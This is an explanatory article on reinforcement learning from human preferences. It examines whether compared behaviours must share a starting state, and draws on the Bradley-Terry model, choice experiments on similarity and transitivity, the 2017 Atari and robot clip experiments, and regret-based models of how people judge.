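# Near-identical comparisons in reinforcement learning from human preferences: why they are wanted and what they restrict

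## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and the claim that the two sides must nearly match

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts, such as a game player, a robot's controller or a chatbot) tries things out, receives a number called a reward for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. A programmer usually writes the rule that sets the reward. In the preference-based version, people compare pairs of behaviours instead, a neural network called a reward model learns to score behaviour in line with their answers, and the agent trains on those scores. Chatbot developers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

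Comparisons are easiest to use when both behaviours start from the same circumstances, such as two answers to one question or two attempts by a robot to clear the same table. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) argued that the need for matching starting points limits the range of tasks the method suits. Whether this is right depends largely on how the method learns rewards from comparisons.

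### Why anyone would learn a reward

Most tasks, unlike games, do not come with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to write that function. Rough substitutes can reward the wrong behavior. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded once all the dirt is gone but detects dirt only through a camera, so it can get the reward by covering the dirt up. The survey also notes that a patient's death during cancer treatment should carry an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms cannot handle one, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite penalty. It adds that when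 a task has several aims, someone has to decide how much weight to give each, often without knowing what the weights should be.

People can instead show the agent what to do, and have it copy them or infer a reward from the demonstrations. This fails when people cannot do the task themselves, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Recognising good work is easier than doing it. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same is true of text, where telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

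A person could also reward each action directly, but an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The reward model supplies the rewards for most of that time. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

People are asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because a seven can mean different things to different judges. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning. But a comparison carries less information than a mark. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers shown may be wrong.

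### From comparisons to a trained agent

Training goes round a loop of three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. The agent acts, software picks pairs of behaviours from the record, and a person says which of each pair is better.
2. Fit the reward model. Software adjusts the network until its scores predict the person's answers as well as they can.
3. Train the agent. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the agent so that its behaviour scores higher.

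The process then repeats, because a better agent does new things, and comparisons of its old behaviour are a poor guide to them. The Interactive Agents Team call such reward models "local", meaning that their scores are useful only for behaviour close to what the agent currently does.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores with answers. Most systems use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the network's score of behaviour A. The model then gives the chance that a person prefers A to B as

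$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 1 more than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

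To fit the network, software minimises a loss (a measure of how badly the predictions did), summed over all the comparisons. For a single pair it is

$$L = -\,[\,y \ln P(A \succ B) + (1 - y) \ln P(B \succ A)\,]$$

where y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and ½ for a tie. Suppose the network currently gives A 4 points and B 3. If the judge picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge picks B it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training pulls the two scores back towards each other. The pull is stronger after a surprise, in the ratio of 73 to 27 here. So if a hundred judges saw this pair and 73 of them chose A, the pulls in the two directions would cancel and the difference would stay at 1. Disagreement between judges is useful, in other words. It is how the network can pick up how much better A is, beyond the fact that it is better.

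Scores of 104 and 103 would have worked as well as 4 and 3, because comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scale. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to average zero before training on them. For behaviour that lasts many steps, they added up the network's score for each step and put the totals into the formula. Because people make mistakes even on easy pairs, they also allowed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which keeps the predicted preference from rising above 95%. Mu, Hu and colleagues (*CLARIFY*, 2025) and Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (*DAPPER*, 2025) still use the same formula and the same kind of loss to train simulated robots.

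The formula takes two scores and does not use the starting points of A and B. A person can compare the tidying of one room with the tidying of another, and the loss can be computed from the answer. If the two sides have to match, the reason must involve the person who judges, what the answer reveals, or the practicalities of making the pair.

### The 2022 statement

The Interactive Agents Team were training an agent to carry out people's requests in a simulated house, and they had raters mark progress within one episode instead of comparing two. They explained in November 2022 that learning preferences by a method "requiring nearly identical, side-by-side judgements" is possible only in a somewhat limited range of tasks. They did not object to comparisons of text, since a language model can write two summaries of exactly the same article, which people can compare without much trouble.

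The team's first doubt about other settings is that the two sides of a comparison may be too different to judge easily. In their simulated house, every interaction had its own room, conversation and tasks, so a rater might have to decide whether fetching a tissue roll in one interaction was done better than building a tower in another. The team found such comparisons difficult, though they base this on experience with their own setup, not on a measured error rate.

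An obvious solution is to reset the environment to its earlier state, have the person try to repeat the same interaction, and let the agent act differently. This is often possible in a simulator. It is harder with a physical robot that has already moved the furniture, and the team call resetting such a system "difficult or tedious".

The team warn that even if a perfect reset gives two long interactions the same start, they can end up incomparable. Two conversations that open with the same request can be about different things five minutes later, because each reply changes what the person asks next.

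They cite Wirth and colleagues on the difficulty of getting comparable behaviours. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues treats a shared starting state as a standard assumption for most algorithms in the field. Some of those algorithms draw one starting state, run two versions of the agent from it, and show an expert both results. A few need a simulator that can start from any state. Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between behaviours from different starting states in practice. That claim looks too strong even at the time, since their own survey discusses the system of Christiano and colleagues, which learned from clips that generally began in different states.

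The 2022 sentence is more careful because the word "requiring" limits its claim to methods that need near-identical pairs, without establishing that every method of learning from comparisons needs them. The claim that such pairs are needed is more doubtful than the claim that they are hard to produce. The difficulty is easy to accept for a robot in a real kitchen, though it varies with the task.

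### The same circumstances, or the same behaviour

"Nearly identical" can mean that both behaviours start from the same context (the same prompt, instruction and state of the world), or that the agent does nearly the same thing twice. The team's argument depends on the first meaning, because under the second there would be nothing left to judge. A pair is matched if the two behaviours share a context and differ in what the agent then does, and unmatched if they start from different contexts.

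*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a popular method for choosing which behaviours a robot shows a person can give a useless question the highest possible score. The method, volume removal, picks the question that should rule out the most candidate reward functions, and its objective is highest when every candidate predicts an evenly split answer. Showing the same behaviour twice produces exactly that split, because every reward function scores the two equally, yet the answer gives "no information at all". In a milder case, a robot looking for a person's preferred speed between 0 and 10 metres per second cuts the range in half by asking whether they would like 4.9 or 5.1. The paper's own method scores a question by how unsure the robot is about the answer, minus how unsure the person would be in giving it. By that measure, the identical pair is the worst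 question.

Mu and colleagues likewise observe that people struggle to choose between highly similar stretches of behaviour, and they train a network to find pairs that lie further apart. Results like these count against near-identical comparisons only when the behaviour itself is nearly identical. If a robot reaches for a plate at 1 metre per second and then, after a reset, reaches for the same plate at 5 metres per second, the two attempts form a matched pair that most people could judge at a glance.

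Similarity in behaviour is also distinct from closeness in quality, which is what the Bradley-Terry model depends on. Kadokawa and colleagues showed five people 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot, together with a reference video of the desired posture, and asked which candidate came closer to it. When the two candidates were about equally far from the target, people could not decide in around 60% of cases. Once the difference in error passed 0.4 on the researchers' scale, all five could always decide. The scale measures only how far each robot is from the target. If the target is 45 centimetres, a robot standing at 37 and another at 53 are both out by 8, so the pair counts as having no gap, though the robots differ in height by 16 centimetres and are easy to tell apart. Five people is a small sample, but the distinction does not depend on the exact percentage. A small score gap (the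 true difference in quality between the two sides) makes a comparison hard however different the two sides look, and a shared context does not widen it.

Researchers still use both matched and unmatched pairs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports human experiments that were all set in one simulated delivery task. Two experiments used pairs with a shared starting state, and a third started every segment from a different state.

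### What to ask of each case

Three questions decide how much a match matters in a given task:

- Can people judge the pair reliably?
- Does the comparison isolate what the agent did from the situation it was in?
- Can anyone produce a matched pair at all?

A comparison can be easy to make and still mislead. Suppose one robot tidies a kitchen with a single dirty cup in it, and another clears most of the mess left by a dinner party. Anyone can say which kitchen looks better at the end, but the answer depends partly on how messy each kitchen was at the start. Wirth and colleagues note that when starting states differ, a preference may reflect either the initial situation or the agent's way of acting, and the algorithm has to determine which.

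Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Say the easy kitchen is worth 3 points to whoever starts in it, and the second robot's work is better by 1. The first robot comes out 2 points ahead, so judges prefer it 88% of the time, and the worse work gets the credit. Put both robots in the same kitchen and the 3 points appear on both sides and cancel. The better worker now wins 73% of the time. (A reward model that can see the starting state might learn to separate the two effects, given enough varied pairs, so an unmatched comparison need not be worthless.)

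The third question depends more on equipment than on people. Both sides must be able to start from the same point, which requires a prompt that can be sent twice, a saved simulator state, or a robot that someone can put back where it was. The answer also depends on how long the two sides stay comparable after that. If matched pairs are not available, learning from comparisons can still work unless people cannot judge unmatched pairs, or their judgements depend more on the starting point than on the agent.

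## What experiments on human choice show about similar and dissimilar options

People choose more consistently between similar options than between dissimilar ones, even when the difference in quality is the same. Psychologists and economists knew this decades before anyone trained a reward model. It conflicts with the Bradley-Terry model, in which choice probabilities depend only on the score gap.

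### Rectangles, ponies and trips to Paris

Amos Tversky and Edward Russo demonstrated the effect in 1969 with rectangles. Their subjects, prison inmates in Michigan, tried to pick the rectangle with the larger area in each of many pairs. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) gives the results for three of the rectangles. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and subjects picked each half the time when comparing the two. The third was slightly larger than both. Subjects correctly picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape, even though the difference in area was the same.

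The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen had described the same problem in 1958 with baskets of goods. In a version credited to L. J. Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle, but still cannot decide between it and the pony.

Tversky retold the story in 1972 with holidays. Some invented percentages make it easier to follow:

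- People split 50/50 between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome.
- 99% take Paris plus a small cash bonus over Paris without it.
- People still split about 50/50 between Paris plus the bonus and Rome.

Real choices follow a similar pattern. He and Natenzon describe a 2012 experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, who recorded thousands of choices between lotteries by 21 Caltech students. They adjusted a risky lottery and a safe one until each student was about equally likely to pick either, then offered a third lottery that was plainly better than the safe one. Students picked the third lottery 95% of the time against the safe one, which it resembled, and 78% of the time against the risky one. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, show something similar. They preferred male B to male A in 63% of trials and A to C in 84%, but B to C in only 69%.

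### What the Bradley-Terry model does with the trips

If people split evenly between Paris and Rome, the two trips have equal scores. For 99% of people to choose Paris with the bonus over Paris without it, the bonus must add ln 99, or about 4.6 points, to the score. Paris with the bonus then also scores about 4.6 points more than Rome, so the model predicts that a bonus of a few dollars would lead 99% of people to choose Paris over Rome.

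No set of scores matches all three answers, so the fitted scores are a compromise. Suppose 100 people judge each pair. Paris plus the bonus wins 149 times in total, Rome 100 times and plain Paris 51 times. The loss is lowest when each option's predicted total wins equal its actual total, and scores of 0.74 for Paris plus the bonus, 0 for Rome and −0.74 for plain Paris meet this condition.

| Choice | People | Fitted Bradley-Terry model |
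|---|---|---|
| Paris plus bonus over Paris | 99% | 81% |
| Paris plus bonus over Rome | 50% | 68% |
| Paris over Rome | 50% | 32% |

Although the totals are all correct, every individual prediction is wrong. The last row is the most troubling because it predicts that people prefer Rome to Paris, which they do not. Plain Paris gets a low score because it kept losing to a slightly better version of Paris. An agent that could offer only plain Paris or Rome would learn from these scores to offer Rome.

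The Bradley-Terry model makes the same kind of error on Tversky and Russo's rectangles, where there is a right answer. When it is fitted to equal numbers of answers about each pair, it predicts that 78% of people will pick the large rectangle over the small one with a similar shape, and 74% will pick it over the small one with a different shape. It also predicts that 57% will pick the differently shaped small rectangle over the other small one, but the two have equal areas and people split evenly between them. The model scores the similarly shaped small rectangle too low because people picked the large one over it more consistently.

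### Dividing the score gap by a distance

Economists have a repair called moderate utility. Henry Halff proposed the formula in 1976, and He and Natenzon worked out exactly which patterns of choice it allows. It gives the chance of choosing i over j as

$$P(i \succ j) = F\left(\frac{u(i) - u(j)}{d(i,j)}\right)$$

where u is the quality of an option, d is a distance that measures how different the two options are, and F is a rising curve that turns the result into a probability. If F is the logistic curve and every pair of different options is the same distance apart, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

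Suppose the bonus is worth 0.1 points, the distance between the two Paris trips is 0.02, and the distance from each of them to Rome is 2. For the two Paris trips, 0.1 divided by 0.02 is 5, and the logistic curve converts this to 99% of people choosing the trip with the bonus. For Paris plus the bonus against Rome, 0.1 divided by 2 is 0.05, so only 51% would choose Paris. If the Rome trip were instead a full point better than plain Paris, ten times the value of the bonus, 1 divided by 2 would be 0.5, and only 62% would choose Rome. So people can easily see a small difference in value between two similar trips but often miss a much larger one between two dissimilar trips.

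Tversky's own explanation was a theory he called elimination by aspects. In his description, which Kohli and Jedidi quote in *Error Theory*, a person thinks of one aspect at a time, with more important aspects more likely to come to mind, and rules out every option that lacks it. An aspect that both options have rules out neither. The two Paris trips differ only in the bonus, so the bonus decides. Paris and Rome differ in nearly everything, so the bonus is one small consideration among many. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give each city's attractions a weight of 1,000 and a one-dollar bonus a weight of 1. Paris plus the dollar then beats plain Paris every time, and beats Rome with probability 1,001/2,001, or 50.02%. When people choose between two options, as He and Natenzon show, elimination by aspects is a special case of moderate utility, where the distance between the options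 is the total weight of the aspects they do not share.

The formula allows a different distance for each pair, but it can't fit every set of choices, because distances must satisfy the triangle inequality. The distance from i to k can't exceed the distance from i to j plus the distance from j to k. Suppose people choose i over j 60% of the time and j over k 80% of the time. The gap between i and k is the sum of the other two gaps, and the distance is at most the sum of the other two distances. The ratio of gap to distance for i and k is therefore at least the smaller of the other two ratios, so people must choose i over k at least 60% of the time. He and Natenzon call this property moderate transitivity (strictly, the third percentage must be higher than the smaller of the other two unless all three are equal), and they prove that any set of choices that satisfies it fits the formula.

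The Bradley-Terry model implies a stricter condition, strong transitivity, under which people must choose i over k more than 80% of the time. The model's exact prediction is 86%. Choices in the rectangle, lottery and frog experiments all violate strong transitivity but satisfy moderate transitivity.

He and Natenzon note that choices among a fixed set of options do not determine the distances between those options, so applying the repair requires a separate way to measure distance. This is simple enough for lotteries, which have a prize and a probability, but it is much less clear how to measure the distance between two chatbot answers or two ways of tidying a room.

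### Phone plans with a right answer

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, proposed one such measure and tested it on a large scale. They calculate the difference in value between two options on each feature, then add up the sizes of these differences to get the dissimilarity. Comparisons are easiest when the overall difference in value is large relative to the dissimilarity. This ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature, because no differences cancel out. If a large advantage on one feature nearly offsets a large disadvantage on another, the ratio is close to 0.

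Their paper illustrates the idea with phone plans. Take a customer who uses 12 GB of data a month:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Price per GB | Total bill | Saving over A | Ratio against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.95 | $4.45 | $64.35 | none | none |
| B | $11.00 | $3.45 | $52.40 | $11.95 | 0.99 |
| C | $32.00 | $1.60 | $51.20 | $13.15 | 0.24 |

Plan C saves more money than plan B, but it is easier to see that B beats A, because their monthly fees are almost the same and only the price of data matters. To see that C beats A, a person has to work out whether cheaper data makes up for a fee that is $21 higher.

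In the experiment, people recruited online chose phone plans for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew. Half of them could earn a bonus that depended on how much money they saved. The bonus averaged $8.98 for choosing the cheaper plan and $4.20 for choosing the more expensive one. Each person made 50 choices, 10 of which were repeats. This experiment and a similar one on payments at different dates produced more than 66,000 decisions on 662 phone-plan problems and 1,097 payment problems.

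People picked the wrong plan about 5% of the time when one plan was better on nearly everything, and about five times as often at the lowest ratios. The size of the saving does not explain this difference, because the saving could take only one of two values by design and the relationship was unchanged when Shubatt and Yang controlled for it. On the difficult problems, people also felt less sure of their answers and more often changed them when the same problem came up again.

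Choices between payments at different dates have no objectively right answer, since some people mind waiting more than others. Shubatt and Yang therefore estimated how much people in general discounted later payments, and counted choices that went against the estimate as errors. The error rate rose from about 5% at the highest ratios to 50%, or chance level, at the lowest. They found the same relationship in existing data on nearly 10,000 lottery problems. Their model explained 72% of the variation in how often people chose each lottery, against 59% for cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk. For phone plans, it explained 36%, against 34% for the best rival model.

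None of these people were judging robots or chatbots, so the case for matched pairs is indirect, but it seems reasonable. Two robots in the same kitchen share its layout and its original mess, so a judge can ignore both. The comparison can still be hard if one robot finishes quickly but breaks a glass while the other is slow and careful. Similarity also stops helping once people can no longer see the difference, as with the highly similar stretches of behaviour that Mu and colleagues describe.

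### Hard comparisons or different tastes

If people's choices split evenly between Paris and Rome, everyone could be undecided, or half could always want Paris and half always want Rome. Si (2026) argues in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that researchers who pool answers from many people can easily mistake differences in taste for difficult comparisons.

Her example comes from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 84% for the last pair, so it looks as though chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But suppose that nobody is ever unsure:

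- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks.
- 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then Fruit Snacks, then M&M's.

These four groups produce exactly the observed percentages. Si developed a statistical test for such cases and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people explained the results better than the difficulty of the comparisons did.

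This weakens some of the older evidence. It may apply even to the rectangles, since some people may consistently see a tall shape as larger than a wide one. It is a much less likely explanation of the phone-plan results, where one answer was right and the same people changed their minds when a problem was repeated. It also doesn't fit the Caltech lotteries well, because the researchers tuned those to each student. Both effects are probably real, and a reward model trained on pooled answers from many people would be subject to both.

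### Adding a third option

The standard model extends from two options to longer lists by making the probability of choosing each option proportional to e raised to its score. This assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options does not depend on what else is on the list, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give the example of a chatbot that has to guess someone's favourite pet when half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the choices are "dog" and "cat", the model gives each 50%. If "feline" is added with the same score, the model gives each word a third, so "dog" loses support to a synonym for "cat". A sensible prediction would leave "dog" at 50% and give the other two 25% each. Psychologists call this pattern the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its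 support from the options it resembles. Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, lists it as one of three central effects in research on how context changes choices, and credits it to Tversky (1972).

Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences about text violate the independence assumption. They argue from examples and did not run an experiment on human judges, but the argument is persuasive because almost any text can be reworded without changing its meaning.

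They also show how this can affect training, using the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, which GPT-3.5 tends to answer briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. Suppose a reward model is trained on the choices of people who mostly prefer detail. If they choose between one answer from each system, the reward model correctly gives GPT-4 higher scores. If they choose among one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it can give GPT-3.5 higher scores, even though a large majority still prefer GPT-4's answers. For example, if 70% of people want detail and divide their choices evenly among the three detailed answers, each of those gets about 23% of the choices, while the short answer gets 30%.

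Comparing two answers at a time avoids this splitting of votes, and Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is "not pronounced" with ordinary pairwise data. Some of it remains, though. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) note in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* that strong transitivity is logically equivalent to a form of independence, a result they credit to Tversky and Russo. The rectangle results therefore violate independence, even though nobody saw more than two rectangles at once.

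### What more answers can fix

If dissimilar pairs only made people less reliable, asking more people would solve the problem. One person judging the similarly shaped rectangles was right 85% of the time. If nine people judged the differently shaped pair, each with a 67% chance of being right and making mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 86% of the time, though it would take nine times as many judgments. Shubatt and Yang's model supports this approach for two-way choices, since it treats difficult comparisons as noisy but not biased towards the worse option. Where people have different tastes, asking more of them measures the split more precisely but doesn't produce agreement.

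Collecting more judgements would not solve the Paris problem. Even with a million judgements of each pair, the fitted predictions would still be 81%, 68% and 32%, because the model cannot represent how people choose. Collecting more judgements of only the easy comparison, between the two Paris trips, makes some of the errors worse. With ten times as many judgements of that pair as of each other pair, the predicted share choosing the trip with the bonus over the one without it rises from 81% to 96%, close to the true 99%, but the predicted share choosing plain Paris over Rome falls from 32% to 17%.

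Mixing close and distant pairs causes the misfit. If every pair were equally distant, the Bradley-Terry model would fit well, though its scores would be closer together and it would need more answers to learn them. The problem therefore doesn't rule out comparisons between different contexts, and it can also affect comparisons within one context. Two responses to the same prompt may differ by a single sentence or have almost nothing in common, and a reward model usually learns from both kinds of pair at once.

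## Short video clips of Atari games and simulated robots

Early work on learning from comparisons relied on pairs that started from the same state. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues instead trained agents on pairs of clips that "generally begin from different states", and their version became the standard one. Both approaches were developed in simulators, where resets are easy, so the choice between them depended partly on whether matching the starting states was worthwhile at all.

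### Two runs from one starting state

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli started both runs in every comparison from the same state. Their software chose the state and ran two candidate policies from it for a short time (a policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions). An expert then said which run looked more like the desired behaviour. This requires a simulator that can start from any state on request.

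Their model of the expert also depends on the shared start. They assumed that the expert compares each run with what an ideal policy would have done from the same state. Write d(A) for the average distance between run A and the ideal policy's runs, added up over every step. The chance that the expert prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(B) - d(A)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is an S-shaped curve (the cumulative normal distribution) and σ is the amount of noise in the expert's answers. If both runs are equally far from the ideal, the chance is 50%. If σ is 1 and A is closer by 1, it is 84%.

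Wilson and colleagues tried this on four simulated problems: swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, balancing a pole on a cart, and riding a bicycle. The runs lasted 10 or 20 steps, except for the bicycle's, which lasted 300 steps, still only a few seconds of riding. The software learned a good policy for all four problems. However, the expert was a program that answered according to the model, so we can't tell from the results whether people find such pairs easy to compare.

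The bicycle also shows that starting two policies from the same position can be useless if the position is badly chosen. From most positions, no policy can keep the bicycle from falling, so both policies look equally bad. Wilson and colleagues avoided this by starting only from positions close to upright.

*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) compares two actions by trying both from the same state. The method sets the simulator to that state, takes the first action and lets the current policy carry on from there. It then returns to the same state and does the same with the second action. The action that leads to the better run counts as the better one. After doing this for many states and pairs of actions, the method trains a model to rank the actions available in any state, and the new policy takes the top-ranked action. In one experiment,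 the simulator's rewards determined which run was better, so again no person had to judge.

Their general framework lets a user compare any two runs, "typically though not necessarily" from the same initial state. But their chess example shows why a shared starting state is useful. Chess commentators mark moves as good or bad, and separately mark positions as better for White or for Black. A brilliant move may be the only way to avoid losing at once and still leave a poor position, while a bad move may miss a checkmate and still leave a good one. In the game they reproduce, Black's thirteenth move is a mistake, but Black was already in difficulty, and White keeps the advantage even after a better alternative. Comparing the two moves from that position identifies the better move, whereas comparing the resulting position with one from another game would mostly show that Black had been losing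 for a while.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could return the simulator to a chosen state. They also pointed out that Wilson and colleagues needed a supply of sensible states to start from. A robot with many joints could never reach most random combinations of positions and speeds.

Their software cut clips out of the agent's ordinary practice instead. Each lasted between 1 and 2 seconds: 1.5 for the simulated robots and about 1.7 for the Atari video games. To choose which pairs to show, the software drew about ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which three separately trained reward models disagreed most. (This was a crude method, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.)

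Judges could pick the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The software discarded every "can't tell" and treated each remaining answer as having a 10% chance of being random. An answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so an experiment needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of someone's time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

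Most judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions partly made up for the lack of a reset. Judges were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and count only what they saw in it. For the Atari games, they were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including whether it had more lives or had reached a higher level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play.

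With 700 human answers per task, agents on the eight simulated robot tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less steady. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, and on one task they were more useful. On that task, the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot was standing upright, which helped the agent learn.

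The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human answers for each:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | With the program's answers, matched or came close to training on the real score |
| Seaquest | With the program's answers, came close in the end, but learned more slowly |
| Q*bert | Also came close with the program's answers, but never beat the first level with human ones |
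| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a great deal with the program's answers, but never caught up |
| Enduro | With human answers, beat the same kind of agent trained on the real score |

On most of the games, human answers did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of answers from the program. Often they did about as well as 40% fewer answers from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Q*bert may be confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the real score gives it little to learn from, but the human judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

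The method could also teach behaviors that had no score. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers collected in under an hour.

Each human result on the standard tasks comes from a single training run, and one author judged the clips for two of the robot tasks. A more important limitation for the question of matching is that the program also judged clips with different starts, and nobody ran the same tasks with matched pairs. The experiments therefore show that unmatched clips can be enough, but not how many answers a common start would have saved.

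### How long a clip should be

The researchers also tried single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, and performance dropped sharply. To get the same results from single frames, they would have needed many more comparisons. The reward model learned more from each clip when clips were longer, but less per frame.

With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips for which the time grew proportionally. Presumably a matched pair would have let people work out the situation once instead of twice, and so made shorter clips practical, but Christiano and colleagues did not test this.

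### Why the different starts did little harm

Every comparison concerned the same fixed task, so judges never had to weigh one kind of task against another. A judge might see one robot in mid-stride and another getting up off the floor, but both were supposed to move to the right.

The clips were also short enough to contain only one or two events, which anyone could judge as good or bad. In Space Invaders, shooting an enemy ship is good and getting shot is very bad. Even on these simple tasks, people could not choose between clips when the screen did not show which was better. The instructions for balancing a pendulum warn of "a lot of ties" when it has fallen, and of many "can't tells" when it is off the side of the screen.

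Another reason clips can start differently is that the reward model scores each moment of a clip from the state of the robot or the last few frames of the game, then adds up the scores. If a robot is already running when its clip begins, a judge who prefers that clip for the running correctly trains the model to score running highly. The reinforcement learning algorithm then has to learn how to get a robot running in the first place. Different starts introduce no error as long as judges choose the clip with more reward in it.

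This also makes the Atari clips different from the two kitchens in the earlier example. A cleaning robot does not choose how dirty its kitchen is, but most clips begin mid-game, in a situation that the agent's own play helped create. The agent benefits from learning which of those situations are good.

### Lucky starts and regret

A problem arises when judges go by something other than the reward in the clip. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks. One clip might begin with the ball already heading for the blocks, and it breaks two of them while the paddle does nothing. In another, the agent just manages to save a ball dropping towards a far corner. Under the contractors' instructions the first clip wins, but many people would say the second was better played.

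Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people's preferences depend more on how well the agent played than on the reward it collected. They measure this by regret, which is how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. Write V for the most reward that perfect play could still earn from a given state. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

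$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \left[\text{reward earned} + V(\text{end})\right]$$

Perfect play has a regret of 0, however bad the situation it started from. To predict a judge's choice, Knox and colleagues use the same logistic curve as before but replace the difference in reward with the difference in regret. (When luck affects the results, they compare each action with the best one by the reward that could be expected from it, so an agent does not get the blame for bad luck.)

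Here is an example in which both episodes end with the clip, so that V(end) is 0:

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Most it could have earned | 5 | 2 |
| Reward earned | 3 | 2 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

Clip A earned 1 point more, so the summed-reward model predicts that 73% of judges will prefer it. The regret model predicts that 88% will prefer B, in which the agent did as well as it could from a poor start. If judges go by regret, software that assumes summed reward will wrongly infer from their answers that B contained more reward than A.

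Now suppose both clips start from the state where 5 points were available. A still has a regret of 2, and B, which earned 2 of the 5 points, has a regret of 3. A is now ahead by 1 point under both models, because the starting state's value is the same for both clips and cancels, as the easy kitchen's 3 points did.

Sharing a start does nothing about the end of the clip, though. With a common start, the difference in regret comes down to

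$$\left[\text{reward}(A) + V(\text{end of } A)\right] - \left[\text{reward}(B) + V(\text{end of } B)\right]$$

The two models agree fully only if the episode is also over at the end of both clips, or the two end states are equally valuable. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Two clips start in the same place and last two steps, so the agent loses 2 points in each. In one, it walks towards the goal. In the other, it walks away, wasting two steps and needing two more to get back, for a regret of 4. The summed-reward model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that 98% of judges will prefer the agent heading towards the goal, which is surely closer to what people would say.

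A game rarely ends within a clip of 1 or 2 seconds, so the agent's situation at the end of the clip ought to matter a lot. The Enduro result fits this. Judges gave credit for closing in on the next car before it had earned any points, and the agent learned faster because of it.

In 2022, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted a set of human preferences better than summed reward did, and that learning with it took fewer answers. But people probably don't compute anything like regret. Computing it requires knowing what perfect play would have achieved, and the Atari contractors had played each game for only about five minutes, so they had at best a rough sense of which situations were promising.

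The 2024 paper offers an explanation for why systems built on summed reward work so well if people do judge by regret. A network trained on such judgements learns a score for each action, which is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every other. An agent that treats these scores as rewards can never total more than 0, and it reaches 0 only by taking the best action every time. It therefore learns the right behaviour, even though its designers mistake the scores for rewards.

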